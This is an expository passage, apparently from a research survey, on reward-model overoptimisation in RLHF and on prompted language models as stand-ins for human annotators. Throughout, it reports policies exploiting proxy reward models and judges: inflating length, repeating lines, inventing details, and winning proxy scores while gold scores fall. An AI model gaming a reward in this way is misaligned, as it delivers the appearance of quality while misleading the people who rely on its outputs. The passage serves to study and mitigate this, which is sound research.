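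Reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain or do the same damage. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be far too large or too small for the other. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both constants, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every size, while *b* fell as the proxy grew.

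More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. A proxy that guesses has a test loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training four times on the same comparisons gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 gave 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

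Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which keeps the two close. In this experiment the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. As in the bell-curve example in the previous section, independent, normally distributed noise only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

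Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even past the point where more text makes an answer worse. They suggest that random error shows up mainly in a, and unfamiliar answers mainly in b. On this reading, larger proxies have a lower b because they generalise better. This is a plausible interpretation of the fitted constants, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

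If unfamiliar answers are the problem, then fresh labels should help. Suppose that the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage, and that a and b stay the same. Each stage then adds (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)), for a total of

d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

The gain from k stages over a single stage is b × d × ln k, so the gain from four stages is twice the gain from two. The researchers derived this formula without running the multi-stage experiment.

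### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several proxies and distrust the scores on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with the 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* as gold, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same labels with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. An invented example shows the difference:

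| Answer | Five proxy scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

One proxy greatly overrates answer A. The mean still selects A, while the two cautious rules select B.

The researchers ran every test with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved on a single proxy's final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean did overoptimise with noisy labels.

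With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. Four or five proxies were enough for most of the benefit.

These results favour ensembles unusually strongly, because five proxies can differ on errors caused by random flips. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences instead in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 Reddit summaries was best.

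Pretraining is a useful source of variety among the reward models in an ensemble. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases when a single model made the selection. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members did not.

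No ensemble of reward models removed the errors all its members shared. Reinforcement learning with an ensemble doubled the length of both the Reddit summaries and the longest passage copied from the post. An assistant trained to be helpful gave roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these outputs highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

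### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), described earlier, has the same problem, even though it trains the policy on preferences without a separate proxy. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic loss with other functions. They ran each method with seven settings of β, which controls how far the policy moves. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

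As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With loose limits on KL, the models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The win rates are therefore good evidence for a curve that rises and then falls, but not for the logarithm in the formula.

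Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the same finite set of preferences equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one preference for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the initial policy gives those two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy could give them 50% each, or it could give them 1% each and put 98% on the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to sequences missing from the data.

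In this study, people supplied the labels and GPT-4 was the judge. The gold–proxy design uses one model for both roles, as did the noise experiments of Gao, Alon and Metzler.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

The 2022 laws describe what happens as the policy moves further from its start, but contain no term for the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supplies one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

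√(min(ln M, K))

The derivation treats optimisation as a search for the best of many possible answers. Each answer has an independent gold score from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy with KL budget K can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The comparison data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of that many scores is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The gain is bounded by the lower of the two limits.

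The researchers also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers uses M comparisons and reveals their order, so the policy can choose the best relevant one. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so for large budgets the achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels lead to the same law because each answer's share of wins becomes reliable as the number of comparisons grows.

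In practice, K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Adding comparisons also raises the gain very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama as the gold model, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of n new answers to each of 128 other prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also replaced best-of-n with "tilting",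 which gives each sampled answer a weight proportional to exp(β × proxy score) and imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gold scores that each formula explains, for best-of-n with the smallest proxy.

| Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Bradley–Terry noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

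Even with the noise described earlier, which reversed about a third of the labels, the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. It is hard to tell √(ln M) from ln M for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels ln M fits slightly better. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, √(ln M) predicted significantly better.

The experiment confounds the number of comparisons with the number of prompts. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore partly reflect the value of new topics, and a dataset with one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts might produce a different curve.

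The theory also leaves out the decline that prompted this line of research. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the data, so a larger KL budget never lowers the expected score. The formula predicts how high the peak is, but not how steeply the score falls after it. With real proxies, the score does fall, because they extrapolate wrongly to unfamiliar answers instead of giving them an average score. The researchers did not test human preferences or a policy whose parameters change during training, and they name both as next steps.

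### When the reward model is a judge

The proxies discussed so far return a number. Newer reward models are often language models that read two outputs and write a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the gold–proxy design to these models in creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge's verdicts matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. The researchers then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of stories, on which they trained proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the proxies were trained to imitate the gold labels and gave only a verdict. The others wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and were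 trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

The researchers then used each proxy to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories per prompt, the proxy chose one, and the policy learned from the choice. Every ten steps the researchers saved a set of stories, and the gold judge compared sets from different stages and runs. They converted its choices into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

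On the fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges matched the gold labels better than the verdict-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 points over all eight, so the gold judge would prefer their stories about 67% of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the difference exceeded the margin of error.

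Even within one training run, a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how good a policy it would train. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. One likely reason is that the accuracy test uses stories written by people, while in training the judge compares stories written by a policy that keeps changing.

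The policies trained by reasoning judges also scored higher with their own judge while scoring lower with the gold judge. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. With a 302-point drop, the gold judge would choose the earlier stories over the later ones about 85% of the time.

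Larger judges helped, as larger proxies had in 2022, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the gold rating peaked at 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

The advantage of verdict-only judges may come partly from the choice of gold judge, which is also a verdict-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original models' preferences when they read unfamiliar stories. The gold and proxy judges would then agree because of their shared origin, regardless of what readers thought. The researchers propose comparing the gold judge with the same model before fine-tuning, on both human-written and policy-written stories, but did not run this test.

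A second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from two of the matched settings. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which the paper calls inconclusive. The result is more informative than that, because the gold ratings in these two settings differ by 135 and 269 points, which implies about 60 wins out of 80. Either the second judge was much more erratic than the gold judge, or the gold judge exaggerated the advantage. Choosing each run's highest-rated stories would also have inflated the gap somewhat.

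The best verdict-only policy also earned high gold ratings in one setting where 94% of its stories began with the same line. Anyone who read several of the stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that sees only two at a time cannot penalise it, and neither could a person who read only one pair.

### Biases that gold and proxy share

The gold–proxy design is circular in the way described in the first section, because a proxy that copied its gold model perfectly would show no overoptimisation even if people disliked the answers. The scaling laws describe how the proxy gets closer to the gold model as it grows larger and is trained on more labels.

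A gold model of the same kind as its proxies probably makes overoptimisation look milder than it is. Both are neural networks with similar pretraining, so a proxy can learn the gold model's scoring patterns more easily than it can learn a person's reasons. When a proxy scores an unfamiliar answer wrongly, the gold model may err in the same direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

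The ensemble study by Eisenstein and colleagues provides direct evidence of this effect. They graded the same policies with a large T5 model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and with PaLM 2, a prompted language model that had not seen those data. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's grades showed more cases than the T5 model's in which further optimisation made outputs worse. Using unrelated models, such as the Llama gold model with Qwen3 proxies, reduces the problem, but models from different companies still learn from much of the same text.

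The gold model's errors can also distort the curve in the other direction. As the policy moves away from ordinary answers, it leaves the gold model's training data as well as the proxy's, so some of the fall in gold score may come from the gold model's errors. A riddle in the 2022 paper shows how unreliable individual gold scores are. The question is what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selection chose the right answer, a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selection chose a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored this wrong answer higher, at 0.55.

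### Checks against human raters

The best human check of the curve comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which predates the gold–proxy design. It trained policies with varying degrees of optimisation against a reward model learned from human judgements, then asked labellers to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. Human judgements therefore also produce a hump, and a gold model's errors can't explain it because no gold model was used.

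Other human results cover only the rising part of the curve. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that people already clearly preferred answers from WebGPT, a system that searches the web, when a reward model chose the best of four. In the human evaluation by Dubois and colleagues, best-of-16 selection with a reward model trained on human preferences raised the model's win rate from 44% to 51%. That is a useful gain, but a d of 1.35 is too early on the curve to show where human preference would start to fall.

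None of these studies fitted a and b to human judgments, so the height and position of the human peak are unknown. An engineer can still use the laws to choose between a larger proxy and more labels. They are a poor basis for deciding when to stop training, because the gold peak may come well after people begin to prefer the earlier outputs.

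## How well do prompted language models stand in for human annotators?

A good language model, prompted to compare two texts, often agrees with the majority of people about as well as another person would, for much less money. It is much worse at reproducing how people disagree. This matters little when the goal is only to get good training labels, but it can ruin an experiment on how training goes wrong.

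### From a prompt to a preference

An LLM annotator is a general-purpose language model with suitable instructions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, built their prompt from four parts: a description of the task, a few worked examples (optional), the source text with two candidate summaries numbered 1 and 2, and the closing words "Preferred Response=". The next thing the model writes should then be "1" or "2". The researchers didn't wait for the answer but read off the log-probabilities of the two numbers, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and computed

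P(first is better) = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.48 and "2" a probability of 0.12, with the rest on other words, the result is 0.8.

The alternative is to use the judgement the model writes, but Dubois and colleagues found that ChatGPT often replied that neither answer was better, even though the prompt told it to choose. To prevent this, they made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less probable, or asked for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false field. When two answers were nearly tied, though, "neither" may have been closest to what a human would say.

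Models also tend to favour a candidate because of its place in the list. Suppose the better summary would win with log-odds g if position had no effect, and that coming first adds b to a summary's log-odds. Lee and colleagues ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities:

P = ½ × [σ(g + b) + σ(g − b)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This average is above one half whenever g is positive, so the better summary wins however large b is, but the bias makes the preference look weaker. With g = 0.5 and b = 2, the two orders give 0.92 and 0.18, which average 0.55, while an unbiased model would have given 0.62. Dubois and colleagues ask only once, in a random order, which halves the number of queries and turns the bias into noise.

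The choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Reddit summaries, the largest model, PaLM 2 L, agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs with a one-line instruction, 77.4% with detailed instructions and 78.0% when it also wrote out its reasoning first. Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement to 69.8%. Using the smallest PaLM 2 model instead lowered it to 62.7%. The researchers suggest this is partly because small models have a stronger position bias.

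Researchers can also use pairwise prompts to choose among many candidates. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model compare every pair of candidate translations and kept the candidate with the most votes. On the previous year's test set, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate alone. But ten candidates require 45 comparisons, or 90 if the model sees each pair in both orders.

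### AlpacaFarm's thirteen annotators

*AlpacaFarm* is still the clearest design for a simulator made of LLM annotators, although its models are long out of date. Dubois and colleagues tested whether a training method developed on simulated preferences would also work on human ones. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions on 10,000 examples. The model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and crowdworkers and the simulator each chose the better one. The researchers trained models with several methods on each set of choices, then compared them with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 test instructions, such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression".

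The simulator imitates two kinds of human variation. To represent differences between people, it uses 13 annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, with different examples and formats. One GPT-4 prompt includes a request for long answers, and another includes a request for short ones. To represent a person's inconsistency, the simulator chooses at random for half of the pairs, which reverses a quarter of the choices and halves the number of queries.

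Without the reversals, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. A thousand comparisons cost $300 from crowdworkers, $12 from the pool, and $6 from the pool with the coin tosses.

Dubois and colleagues screened their crowdworkers rather than sampling them at random. They kept 16 of 34 applicants, and all 16 had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of the test questions. They later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This may have been sensible, but it also made the remaining workers' judgements look more like the model's.

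When the researchers took four simulated answers and four human ones per pair, the two majorities differed on 38% of pairs, which is more than readers might expect from the 65% figure. The researchers call this a low bias. Two groups of four people would also differ on some pairs, but the study doesn't report how many.

### Did the simulator rank the methods correctly?

The table shows how often each model's answers beat Davinci003's. In the first column, the simulator supplied the training preferences and the final grades. In the second, people supplied both.

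| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| expert iteration (imitating best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| imitating the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The rank correlation of 0.98 mentioned in the first section includes four models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA. These four differ so much in quality that almost any grader would put them in the right order. Without them, the correlation is 0.94, based on six models, two of which were not trained on preferences. The other four are the first four rows of the table, and they are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

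The evidence that the simulator ranks methods as people do is good, but weaker than the figure of 0.98 suggests. Two further methods did badly in development, and the researchers never tested them with people, so the study could not have detected whether the simulator wrongly rejected a good method.

The sizes of the gains match less well. PPO raised the win rate by about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people, but expert iteration raised it by 5 points in simulation and only 1 with people. Imitating the preferred answers made no difference in simulation and lowered the win rate by 6 points with people. Each win rate is uncertain by about 1.7 points, which could account for much of the mismatch.

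### Why the simulator needs noise

When Dubois and colleagues trained models on human preferences, the win rate rose and then fell as they optimised harder, which is the overoptimisation described in the previous section. The noisy pool of simulated raters reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people at least as well as the pool did, but its win rates kept rising, and it ranked best-of-1,024 far above PPO, the reverse of the human result. A researcher who chose the simulated rater with the highest agreement would have greatly overestimated how far these methods can safely be optimised.

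The researchers' explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. A reward model that fits some wrong labels will mis-score text with certain features, and a system can then exploit those features repeatedly. Random errors in the labels can therefore do lasting damage, whereas random errors in the reward would only slow the system's learning.

Further runs showed that the reversals were the main cause of overoptimisation. It did not appear when the 13 annotators were used without reversals, but it did appear with one GPT-4 prompt with reversals. The researchers tried reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced the effect, so the rate is not an estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

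The 25% reversal rate also seems too high. The researchers measured variability as the share of answers that differ from the majority of three others from the same source. People scored 0.35, the pool 0.26, and the pool with reversals 0.43. Matching the human figure would require a lower reversal rate, probably well below 25%, and at that rate the simulator might not have overoptimised at all. If so, something other than random inconsistency contributes to the human curve, perhaps the lasting differences of taste that Kreutzer and colleagues saw among their students.

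Researchers need a noisy simulator to study training, because the noise makes it realistic, but a consistent one to train a model for use. Training with PPO on the noisy pool's preferences did not raise the model's win rate with human judges (see the first section). PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt's preferences raised it from 44% to 50%, about half the gain from human preferences.

### What carries over to summaries and translations

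The design of *AlpacaFarm* carries over easily to summarisation and translation, though its numbers probably don't. Researchers can still vary the simulated annotators, check the ranking of methods against people, and look at the whole training curve as well as the agreement rate. But annotators can check a summary or translation for errors against its source text, which is harder with a general answer about the Great Depression. Human agreement also differs between tasks. Lee and colleagues cite 73% to 77% for a well-known set of Reddit summaries, compared with 66% in *AlpacaFarm*, so a simulator of summary readers might need fewer reversals.

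Length matters less in translation because the source text largely determines it. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, and training roughly doubled the length of the answers. Some of the extra text was false. When asked who made Berlin, the model trained in simulation wrote that the Romans had conquered the city and named it "Berlinium", and the model trained on human preferences wrote that Otto von Bismarck had been its mayor. Neither kind of annotator had much reason to check. Annotators judging a summary can compare it with the source document, which an invented fact would contradict or go beyond.

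### AI feedback for Reddit summaries

Lee and colleagues tested LLM annotators on summarisation. They trained one small reward model on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and another on PaLM 2 L's preferences between the same summaries. They then used each to train a small summariser by reinforcement learning. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the preferences come from people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they come from an AI model. The RLAIF labels were averaged probabilities, such as 0.6 to 0.4, and the researchers estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

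People then ranked the summaries. They preferred the RLAIF summaries to those from the starting model 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not significant. When they compared RLAIF and RLHF directly, they preferred each 50% of the time. Because people did the final grading, this is much better evidence than a high score from another model.

Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L agreed with human annotators on 78% of pairs, but they counted only pairs where the human annotator had been very sure. Those pairs are the easy ones, so the result is less impressive than it looks beside the 73% to 77% agreement between humans.

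Agreement also only loosely predicted how good the finished summariser would be. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the annotator, agreement dropped by 15 points, but the summariser's win rate over its starting point fell only from 71% to 68%. This fits the earlier finding that learners can average out a lot of error if it isn't systematic. Agreement still has some effect, since in another experiment two summarisers that differed only in the agreement of their labels performed significantly differently.

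The small annotator did better still without a reward model in between. Lee and colleagues asked it to score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and used the average score under its own probabilities,

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. People preferred the result to the version with a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from old summaries and grows stale as the summariser changes, while the annotator can read whatever comes next.

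The RLAIF and RLHF summaries differed in some ways despite the even split between them. Reading through them, the researchers noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes included invented details, such as an age of 20 for an author who had never given one. RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences and stock endings like "How do I get over this?" When annotators ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not significant, but with so few examples, only a large difference would have been.

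### Translations: good at systems, uneven on sentences

The annual WMT competition tests language models as graders of translation alongside older metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how well each grader's confidence that one translation system beats another matches the human raters' confidence. They also measured how often each grader puts two translations of the same text in the same order as people do, counting ties. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs.

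| Grader | Ranking systems | Ranking single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reference | .849 | .489 |
| Claude 4, no reference | .833 | .352 |
| TASER, a prompted reasoning model with a reference | .846 | .549 |
| YiSi-1, compares word meanings with a reference | .791 | .558 |
| chrF, counts shared character sequences | .789 | .554 |
| Sentinel-cand, sees only the translation | .572 | .494 |

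The language models were best at ranking systems, where errors on individual texts cancel out. A simulated rater has to rate individual texts accurately, and GPT-4.1 was slightly worse at this than Sentinel-cand, a program that scores translations without access to the source text. Lavie and colleagues had no firm explanation for why the old metrics did so well, but they had picked unusually difficult and long passages, which may have hurt the newer graders.

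A year later, the best models led on both measures. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces results from the 2026 competition for eight language directions. This time the second measure was the correlation between score differences, so the figures aren't comparable with those for 2025. Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted without a reference, scored .736 on single texts and .924 on systems, against .601 and .890 for chrF. The Tencent team writes that all the graders based on language models clearly beat conventional metrics, but its table includes one built on Llama 3.3 that scored only .510 on single texts, below chrF.

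LLM annotators are less dependable when translations are very bad. In the 2025 data, some systems answered in the wrong language, dialect or script. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each grader found the translations that one person had rated below 10 out of 100, using a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. A second person outscored Claude 4 for Egyptian Arabic (98% to 77%), Bhojpuri (78% to 61%) and Serbian (86% to 73%), but GPT-4.1 outscored the second person for Icelandic and Russian.

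Prompted language models have an advantage over learned metrics because fewer translation systems have been trained to score well with them. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that had probably trained on automatic metrics, the learned metric COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from .709 to .770, while GPT-4.1's changed little (.849 to .840). Few of those systems had been tuned to score well with GPT-4.1. This advantage may not last, because language models will have the same problem as COMET-22 as more developers train on their ratings.

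### Summaries: the verdict depends on the question

How well an LLM annotator matches people on summaries depends on what it judges. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a fact-by-fact judge of meeting summaries with two people on 741 items. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other on completeness (kappas of 0.76 and 0.71), but less well on conciseness (0.63 with both) and on faithfulness to the meeting (0.62 and 0.57). The study used a balanced sample. The judge rated about 79% of the facts faithful, so in a random sample, someone who always answered "faithful" would have agreed with it about 79% of the time.

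Two strong models can also give very different verdicts on the same summaries. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged invented content in none of 1,000 summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it in 25.5%. Five people then reviewed 100 cases in which the two judges differed. They sided with Claude in 84% and with GPT-5.2 in 38%, so some cases must have been counted for both. Training a summariser on GPT-5.2's verdicts would not have penalised invented content.

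Reports of near-human agreement also need care with the arithmetic. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three people scored how much of the content each summary covered, and their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.78. The model's correlation with their average was 0.71, which the paper describes as comparable to the lower end of human agreement. But an average of three people is less noisy than one person, and so easier to match. If r is the typical correlation between two people, a fourth person of the same kind should correlate with the average of three at

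√3 × r / √(1 + 2r)

which is 0.83 for r = 0.76. By that standard the model was clearly worse than another person.

### Length and self-preference

Position bias is the easiest fault to correct, because the researcher can swap the order of the candidates. Length bias is harder to correct because people also prefer longer answers, so a simulated annotator can match human preferences and still be a poor judge of quality. Length can have a large effect on the results. When Dubois and colleagues limited ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 characters, their simulated annotators preferred them to Davinci003's 61% of the time. Without the limit, and with slightly different annotators, the figure was 89%.

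Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text. It is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, the model's text may actually be better. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated annotators, nine of which ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79%, while people gave it 70%. The gap could be favouritism, but the simulator also rated most weak models lower than people did. It may just have been more consistent, which pushes win rates away from 50% in both directions.

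One remedy is to compare a model's verdict with those of other models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the self-preference of a judge as

Δ = (win rate its own family gets from it) − (average win rate that family gets from the other judges)

The differences (Δ) were small, and Qwen's was −2.78 percentage points, so it judged its own family more harshly than the other judges did. This comparison removes the effect of real quality, but also of any taste that all the models share. If every model overrated machine-written text by the same amount, each Δ would be zero.

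*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines which models' texts each model selects. It provides some evidence that models share a preference for machine-written text, but finds no detectable additional preference for a model's own.

The results for summaries are milder. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models judged their own summaries, one another's and human ones. Like the human raters, all five preferred the human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. Their scores for coherence and conciseness shifted partly towards the machine-written summaries. A researcher who asks only for an overall preference can't tell which of these qualities decided it. Researchers also need human ratings to detect a bias that the models share, because adding more models to a panel won't reveal it.

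### Tests for replacing an annotator

How much agreement is enough? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that researchers have no agreed way to decide, and propose a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well the model's answer matches those of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's answer does.
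2. Compute ρ_f, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

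Suppose three people and a model compare two summaries. The first two people and the model choose A, and the third person chooses B. If we leave out the third person, the model matches both of the remaining people and the third person matches neither, so the model wins this item. If we leave out the first person, the model and that person each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

The allowance ε makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. If ρ_f is 0.80 and ρ_h is 0.85, the person is slightly better. With ε = 0.15 and 100 items, the model still wins with a p-value just under 0.05, before the correction in step 4. That may be the right decision for someone on a budget, but winning means only that the model is good enough for its price, not that it is as good as a person.

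Calderon and colleagues tried six models, the best of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, with four prompting techniques. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This shows that a suitable annotator often exists, but not that a given one will be suitable. A newer proposal, *AltRA-Test* (2026), tests whether the model agrees with the human annotations at least about as well as the people agree with one another. It rejects accuracy against the majority vote as a criterion because individual people don't match the majority perfectly either.

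### The majority, the spread and one person's view

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂), the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, with a model's estimate of it. That probability is the share of people who would choose y₁. A simulator could aim to reproduce that share, the majority's choice, or one particular reader's choice. High agreement with human annotators is mostly evidence that a simulator can reproduce the majority's choice.

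Suppose that on every pair of summaries, 70% of people prefer one and 30% the other. Two people picked at random then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Consider two programs:

| Program | Agrees with the majority | Agrees with a random person | Its split over many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 70% | 100 to 0 |
| answers as a random person would | 70% | 58% | 70 to 30 |

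The first program beats every human annotator on agreement and would do very well on Calderon and colleagues' test, but it shows no disagreement. The second reproduces the spread exactly but looks mediocre on those measures. Something like the first case seems to happen in practice. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted web documents into categories, and each of them agreed more with two language models than with the other five people.

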